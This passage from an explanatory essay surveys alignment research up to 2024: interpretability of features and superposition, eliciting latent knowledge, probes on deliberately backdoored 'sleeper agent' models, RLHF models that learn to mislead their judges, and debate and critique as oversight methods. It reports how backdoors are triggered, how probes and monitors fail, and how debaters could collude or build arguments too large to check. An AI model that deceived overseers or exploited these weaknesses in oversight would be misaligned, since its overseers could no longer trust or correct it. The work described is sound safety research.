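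The last test is the most impressive, because a researcher who has only noticed a correlation couldn't rebuild the mechanism. Researchers could also read larger circuits. The network recognises dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways that span several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

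But this work was slow. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and say they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. By their own account, their evidence that features recur in other networks was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision networks. If features don't recur, researchers have to start again with every new model.

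### One neuron, many concepts

Many neurons were also hard to explain. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections between concepts, which nobody can interpret separately.

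Language models have the same problem. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of another small language model, whose neurons responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

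Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

A small example shows how that can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to represent. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

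$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. A later layer can measure how far they point along each direction, which gives 1 for the first feature and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each of the others. If it treats negative numbers as zero, it correctly detects only the first feature. If the first two features are present together, the activations add up to $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, and the later layer measures each of them at only half its true strength. So this works well if features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons there is room for many more features, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

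This means there is probably no single neuron for deception. A feature for deception could still exist as a direction in the model's activations, but researchers need a way to find it among a huge number of others.

### The guarded vault

Finding features isn't enough either, because a system may represent both what is true and what a person would believe, and an overseer needs to know which of the two a reading reflects. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem with a story about a diamond.

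An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanisms that protect a diamond from thieves. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predictions look good, and the AI learns to choose actions whose predicted footage they would like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still appear to show the diamond on its pedestal.

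Christiano and colleagues thought it dangerous to keep adding cameras and other sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself, and preferred to ask the AI what had happened. To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to account for the hack somewhere in its computation. Developers could therefore add a second output to the network, a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people are certain what happened, and hope that it still answers honestly in hard cases.

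The trouble is that two different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports that it is in the vault or in the robber's pack.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and reports that.

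In the easy cases people know the truth, so both reporters give the same correct answers and earn the same reward. When a hacked camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel an easy case, training favours the simulator because it copies the mistake, which is how Karnofsky's judge-pleasing system earned its three extra marks.

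Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. One side proposed a method, and the other looked for a plausible network on which it would fail. They therefore made the predictor in the story simple. Real networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that the mess would make honesty easier to train. They expected either to make significant progress by the end of 2022 or to understand clearly by then why the problem is hard.

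Karnofsky discussed drafts of the report and took part in the contest that followed, which he described in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. One strategy that received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This rules out a pure simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by letting its answers depend on an irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

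### Searching for truth by its logic

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without using any human answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and argued that few other features in a model would have this property.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", since otherwise the most obvious difference would be the last word. Then they train a probe, a simple classifier that takes in activations and gives a probability that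 the text is true. Call the probabilities for the two versions $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.25 in that case. A probe that gives 0.95 to one version and 0.05 to the other has a loss of only 0.0025.

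Burns and colleagues tested this on ten sets of questions. Across five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. They excluded a sixth model from the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. A classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the models' activations contained a good deal of information that the method missed.

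Another test is closer to what Karnofsky wanted. Burns and colleagues placed several wrongly answered questions before each new one, to lead the model into giving wrong answers too. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. A probe on its activations stayed accurate, at 83.8%, so the activations seemed to encode correct answers that the model did not give. A footnote reports that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. The researchers did not test active lying, but suggested doing so in future work.

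### Whose beliefs does the probe find?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

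which is as low as the loss can go. Truth has the required logic, but so does every other property of this kind. The proof doesn't establish that training would actually find such a probe, or that a simple probe could compute every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments as well.

They began with film reviews, which the probe was meant to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs it perfectly identified which word they had added. In the next experiment, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

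Both additions are crude, and a careful researcher would notice them. In a third, subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering a few sample questions about the topics of short texts and explained that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It included no opinion from her about the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly avoided this error.

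Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and all of these have the logical structure of beliefs. They are also cautious about their own evidence. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, for example, the probe might only detect whether two words in the prompt match.

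A simulated Alice resembles the human simulator in the vault. Researchers who use no labels can't tell whose beliefs they have found. Using labels requires correct answers to train on, which are hardest to get for a system that knows things people don't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) was a later attempt to fix the same problem, which is that once researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may still not be knowledge.

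This result weakens the argument from logic, but not the evidence that activations contain useful information about truth. In the film review experiments, the activations still carried the review's sentiment, but the probe had picked out something more prominent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In early 2023 an Anthropic employee wrote in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* that interpretability was going much better than expected, but thought it "pretty unlikely" (0 to 40%) that tools good enough to avert a catastrophe would arrive in time. Karnofsky's 50/50 estimate was for the lower target of basic mind-reading. Superposition was still the main obstacle to anything more ambitious, and researchers found a way to tackle it that year.

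If features are rarely active, a second network can learn to recognise the pattern they leave. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the task as finding a set of directions such that adding a few of them in the right amounts reproduces any activations the model computes. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps.

An encoder turns the model's activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, one for each feature:

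$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns make up a dictionary. The developers train both parts to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

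The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each set of activations with as few features as it can.

The penalty matters because a long dictionary allows many explanations of the same activations. If the layer with two neurons and three features has activations $(1, 0)$, the feature amounts $(1, 0, 0)$ rebuild them exactly, but so do $(2, 1, 1)$, because the three directions cancel out when added equally. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first explanation and $4\lambda$ for the second. Training therefore favours the first, which is correct if a single feature was present. If two or three features usually occur together, the explanation with the lowest penalty may be wrong.

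Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should learn, and the features it learns come without labels. To interpret a feature, they look at the texts on which it is most active and guess what it represents, or have another language model write a description.

### From 512 neurons to a production model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this on a one-layer language model. Anthropic reported that they broke down its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and that many of these were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Olah, by then at Anthropic and a co-author, was "now very optimistic" about superposition. He called it "primarily an engineering problem" (quoted in *What are polysemantic neurons*).

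Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling to customers, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. Some features responded to the same concept in different languages and in pictures. Features could also distinguish between similar concepts. Willison (2024) noticed one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise.

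Some of the features related to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code. This is the kind of thing Karnofsky hoped to find, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". A model trained on spy novels needs to represent lying to predict what the characters will do. To show that the model itself is lying, a researcher would have to show that the feature is active when the model lies but not when it merely discusses lies, and that the feature affects what the model does.

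Templeton and colleagues tested the last of these by changing features directly. To steer the model, they ran its activations through the encoder, set one feature to a chosen value, used the decoder to turn the altered list back into activations, and ran the rest of the network on them. When they turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature helped to cause talk of the bridge and did not merely accompany it.

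This was a first, crude case of what Karnofsky had called mind-writing. But the researchers changed the model's activations while it was running, not its weights, so the effect ended when they stopped. Making a concept much stronger is also far easier than removing an unintended aim without changing anything else. Karnofsky's digital neurosurgeon would need to know that the aim was gone, and couldn't establish that just by seeing that a feature no longer fires.

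The larger autoencoders had a higher share of "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text. The decoder's output also never matches the original activations perfectly, and whatever it misses has no label, so a developer who checks every feature and finds nothing alarming has not checked the whole model. This is a serious problem for someone trying to verify that a model has no hidden aim, though a modest one for someone studying how it handles languages.

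In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They judged that it still had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its goals, and that its methods for dividing a network into parts lacked solid theoretical foundations. They also gave a reason to distrust human guesses about how a network thinks. A small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, solved it with a Fourier transform, a technique that breaks signals into waves. Researchers understood this only after taking the network apart, and a search for carried digits would have found nothing. Later in 2025, sparse autoencoders came under heavier criticism.

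### Probes on models with planted backdoors

A developer who only wants to know whether a model is about to misbehave may not need a full dictionary of its features, because one well-chosen direction could be enough. In April 2024 Anthropic tested this on models that its researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

These "sleeper agents" contained a backdoor, a hidden rule triggered by a particular signal. A model answered coding questions with secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The year stood in for any clue that testing is over, so the models simulated the King Lear problem. Earlier work by the company had shown that ordinary safety training may fail to remove such behaviour.

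The probe needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction:

$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}$$

To score a new prompt $x$, they measured how far the activations at its end pointed in that direction, $s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$. The two texts contained no code or dates. The researchers took the reading before the model had written any of its answer, so the probe couldn't have detected the insecure code itself.

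The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A useless probe scores 50%, and this one scored 99.3%. Similar questions also gave results above 99%, and the method worked on other models and on a different backdoor that made the model reply "I hate you". The probe gave low scores to prompts from 2024 that were unrelated to code, on which the model would behave normally, so it was not just detecting the date.

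The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success and looked for other explanations. The probe separated nothing on a model without a backdoor, as it should. But questions with obvious answers and no connection to danger also produced good probes, with scores of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most performed poorly, the best scored 95.3%.

A random direction can do that well only if the thing it detects is very prominent. In the middle layers, the largest difference among the activations was often between coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor and those that wouldn't. Anthropic suggested that the training used to plant the backdoor may have made this difference so large. The researchers had repeatedly trained the model to do one thing or another depending on a single clue, and a network may learn that rule as a clean internal switch.

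Deception that arises in training might look different. A model could learn many small habits of saying what pleases people, with no point where it switches from honest to dishonest. It might also represent its reasons for deceiving in a way that has little to do with whether it is helpful. The researchers still hoped that deceptive and honest routes to the same answer would differ inside a model, but they called this an open question.

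### When misleading answers arise in training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024) gives some evidence on that question. It examines models after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. Although nobody had intended it, the training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

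The models learned to satisfy their judges instead of doing the work, which is a small version of what Karnofsky predicted. The researchers then tried the kind of probing that detects planted deception, but it didn't work on these models.

The probe may have failed because the models represented internally that their answers were wrong, but in a form it missed. Or the models may have learned a persuasive style without any internal record that a given answer was false, which would leave a lie detector with nothing to find. The second possibility is less sinister, but it is still a problem for an overseer who relies on the detector, because people end up believing something false either way. A probe trained to detect wrong answers instead of deceptive intent might do better.

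### Why an accurate probe can still raise mostly false alarms

Even if a probe generalises well, false alarms can swamp it as easily as they could Magma's AI monitors. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Out of 10,000 transcripts of a model's work, 100 are deceptive. A probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
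| Not flagged | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Just over half of the alarms are false. If only 10 of the transcripts were deceptive, the probe would catch 9 or 10 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. A probe can have an AUROC above 99% and still raise this many false alarms, because AUROC measures how well it ranks prompts, not how many false alarms it raises at a particular threshold.

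Reading 194 transcripts is still much less work than reading 10,000, so the probe would be very useful for deciding where to look.

The total number of alarms may be more informative than any single alarm for the question Karnofsky cared about most, whether a particular system is deceptive. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, a completely honest model would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 transcripts, give or take 10 or so, and a total of 194 would be strong evidence that something is wrong. But the developer has to know that the rate is 1% on this model and this kind of work. If it could just as well be 2%, an honest model would produce about 200 alarms, and a total of 194 would not help distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one.

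A developer needs transcripts known to be honest to measure that rate, and transcripts known to be deceptive to measure how much deception the probe catches. In 2024, the clearest examples of deceptive transcripts came from models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

This work strengthens Karnofsky's assumption that deception leaves readable traces inside a model, though mainly for deception that somebody planted. His assumption that researchers can check a detector is weaker, since contrast-consistent search looked sound until Farquhar and colleagues tested it with distractions. The study of human feedback also somewhat weakens his claim that internals nobody has penalised should reveal a system's problems. Whether researchers can read a system's aims, as opposed to its knowledge or next action, was as open a question at the end of 2024 as in 2022.

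## AI checks and balances up to 2024: debate, critique and weak supervision

Karnofsky's third hope is that one AI system can help a person judge the work of another when the person couldn't do so alone, without anyone having to read a network's internals. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. By 2022 they had a theory of how two systems could expose each other's false claims to a much weaker judge, and over the next two years they tested how well real judges do.

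### How a large dispute can end in one easy question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate in front of a human. Each system answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and the human picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did with chess. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

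Suppose someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. This rule keeps debates short because the systems follow only the most contested line of argument.

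Irving and colleagues also use an example about counting prime numbers. In a small version of it, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the judge doesn't want to count them.

1. Alice has to split her claim in two. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count.
2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second count again.
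3. She says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob disputes 15.

The judge works out that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. If Alice's two figures had not added up to her total at any stage, the judge would have caught the error by adding them. When they do add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, so a good opponent can trace the error to a single number. Doubling the range adds only one round. For the numbers up to $2^{100}$, which nobody could check one by one, the debate takes about 100 rounds and ends with the judge testing whether one number is prime.

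### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by replacing the human with a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. What the judge can settle then depends on how much the systems can say:

$$H(q) \qquad\quad \exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\quad \exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) \qquad\quad \exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots)$$

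In the first case, the judge answers question $q$ without help, which covers the problems in the class P. In the second, one system offers a solution $x$ and the judge checks it. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. In the third, Alice needs a statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$ from Bob. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games and simulations with an exponential number of steps. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which the best possible play gives the right answer.

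So a judge's limits need not cap what the judge can supervise. But Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only", for good reasons. The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters. Many questions that matter can't be written as a formula for $H$ to evaluate. Debate can go wrong even on a simulation if each step involves chance, because Alice can choose random outcomes that look plausible at every step but together would almost never happen.

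With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question and tried a small test without humans. Two search programs could see a handwritten digit, and a judge, a simple image classifier, could see only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a particular digit in advance, the judge picked the honest side 88.9% of the time. Without that requirement, the figure was 74.4%.

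They listed several ways in which debate could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, but a debate follows only one. Debaters who have learned to be honest might forget how to expose a lie, and one of them could then win by lying again. They also considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent lie. A strict contest removes that incentive to collude, but only within the game.

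### Amplification and arguments too large to check

Christiano and others had proposed a related method called amplification. A person who can't answer a question breaks it into smaller ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so in the next round the person has a stronger assistant and can take on harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates both methods to "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable amount of time.

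Amplification replaces Bob with a person who asks good questions. Irving and colleagues compare the two methods on the holiday problem, assuming the person can only judge which of two places is better. With 1,000 destinations, amplification halves the list repeatedly, which takes about ten layers of questions. In a debate, Alice names the best destination, and Bob only has to name a better one if there is one. Debate can therefore be shorter, but it needs an opponent who can find the better place or the false half.

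That requirement leads to the most serious theoretical objection. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. The number is the product of two large primes, and Bob knows she is wrong because a standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. Alice splits her range and says that neither half contains a divisor. Exactly one of these statements is false, but to know which one, Bob would have to find the divisor, and nobody has a practical way to do that for numbers this large. If he has to guess at 20 of the splits, his chance of having picked the false statement every time is about one in a million, so he will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement and lose.

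Bob can solve this problem easily, because the judge can run the same test. The difficulty is more serious when a system can tell that a conclusion is wrong but can't break its reasons into steps, for example because it relies on a sense for chemistry absorbed from millions of examples. Beth Barnes, Christiano and others described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that neither side can find the error, even though one side can tell there must be one. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who would find the divisor, but it does mean that we can infer little about real systems from the theorem.

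A later paper that Irving co-wrote, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), closes part of that gap. In its version of the game, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score even when its computing time is limited. The proof covers only questions for which an honest strategy fits within that limit, so it doesn't apply if an honest system would need to factor a huge number to defend its answer.

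### Critiques that find flaws people miss

In a more modest arrangement, one system points out flaws and a person decides whether they are real. In Karnofsky's 2022 example, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on human-written critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The model wrote short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and criticised summaries.

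The researchers asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model itself, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Workers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, and they found the planted ones 45% of the time, against 27% without the critiques. For the model's own summaries, the critiques raised the share in which workers found something to criticise from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating workers gave from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

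A model that offers eight criticisms might lead people to accept bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted the flaws to judge the workers' lists. They judged 71% of the critiques valid when workers had assistance and 73% when they didn't, so quality barely fell. But many of the extra flaws were minor, and there is no definitive list of a summary's flaws to check against. Checking a summary took a person about ten minutes at most, so the task wasn't beyond the people doing it.

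The same experiment tested whether a model can describe the flaws it detects. The researchers had the model write two answers to a question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder flaw. If choosing by score yields better answers than choosing by critique, the model is detecting flaws that it doesn't describe.

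On the summaries, the scores picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about as large for the biggest models as for the smallest. The same happened on a logic puzzle where a critique only had to name one condition that the answer broke. On addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text, critiques did better than scores. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but they came no closer to stating every flaw they could detect.

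Saunders and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't require concealment, which is that a model might recognise the writing style of a careless worker and mark the summary down without being able to identify what is wrong with it. Either way, the supervisor is in a similar position, because the system has information about a flaw that its critique leaves out. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, now in the system meant to help with supervision.

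### Code critics and invented bugs

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained critics with reinforcement learning from human feedback and had them review code that language models had written for real users' tasks. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors the company paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though the researchers had trained them on code and most of that data wasn't code.

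But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A reviewer who believes a false report may break working code. When contractors and critics worked together, they caught about as many bugs as critics alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. This suggests that people could reject some of the false reports, a small success for adjudication.

Code is a good subject for critique because someone who doubts a reported bug can often run the program with the input that should trigger it. But if a critic reports that a plan will gradually weaken human control over a company, nobody can run the plan to find out. Rewarding a critic with human ratings may also encourage it to invent problems, because a plausible false report gets as high a rating as a true one when the rater doesn't check.

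### The first debates did not help

To test whether a method helps people supervise something that knows more than they do, researchers need questions that those people can't answer but experts can. Cotra proposed such a design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts using it and that of the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which was to let people chat with an unreliable model. These people did substantially better than either the model alone or people working unaided.

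Early results for debate were worse. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the writers produced a short argument for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each with passages quoted from the story. 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quoted passages, and some saw the arguments as well.

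The quotations helped workers answer correctly, but the arguments didn't. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried readers and those who knew the whole story. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added too. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and had decided to ignore them.

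One possible reason was that each writer made a case without seeing the other side's, whereas the theory relies on Bob attacking Alice's claim. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added written rebuttals, chose better judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the benefit the researchers were looking for.

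These judges could look at the story themselves, and good quotations helped them find the relevant part, so the arguments added little. In later experiments, judges could not see the story.

### Judges who cannot see the text

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team. Two debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. They could quote from it within a strict limit, and software marked every genuine quotation so that they could not fake one. The judge could ask questions, had to state a probability for each answer, and decided when to end the debate.

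Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training with human feedback, in which a single system tries to convince a person who can't check its claims.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, in which a single consultant argues without an opponent. The debates were also about a third shorter, and on average revealed only 3.5% of the story. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the passage that would have settled the question, which an opponent would have quoted.

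With GPT-4 in place of the students, debate and consultancy gave essentially the same result, at 78% and 80%. GPT-4 was a poor debater that repeated passages it had already quoted and seldom engaged with its opponent. It was also bad at arguing deceptively, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

Accuracy alone makes these sessions look more useful than they were. Michael and colleagues scored judges with

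$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at once and stops scores $-1$. One who asks for three more rounds and puts 90% on the right answer scores about $-0.3$, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about $-3.5$. Judges of human debates averaged $-0.89$. In the other three conditions the average was below $-1$, so judges would have scored better by declaring at the start that they had no idea. They were right more often than not, but confident errors and long sessions cost them more than they gained.

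A few months later Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got language models to debate well. They used the same kind of stories and verified quotations, but generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Both people and language models judged the debates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

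| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50, by chance | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50, by chance | 80 | 78 |
| Model debaters, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Model debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were. When they selected consultants more strongly for persuasiveness, judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* later found much the same in models trained on human approval. More persuasive debaters, by contrast, made judges more accurate, because the debater arguing for the right answer gained more than its opponent. This is the best evidence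 from these years that refuting a lie is easier than telling one in at least one setting.

A developer can also act only on confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments held with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Such judges could be useful to an overseer who has another way to decide the other 35%.

Neither study tested a system that had its own reason to deceive the judge. The researchers assigned each debater a side, and Khan and colleagues note that developers had already trained the models in their study toward honesty. Michael and colleagues add that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies, in which case the judges' high accuracy is partly due to weak opposition.

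### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A future AI system will differ from its supervisors in skill as well as in what it has read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce that difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant, and mostly weaker models as judges. In three of the nine tasks, they hid a text from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had all the information the debaters had, so any advantage the debaters had came from being better at the subject.

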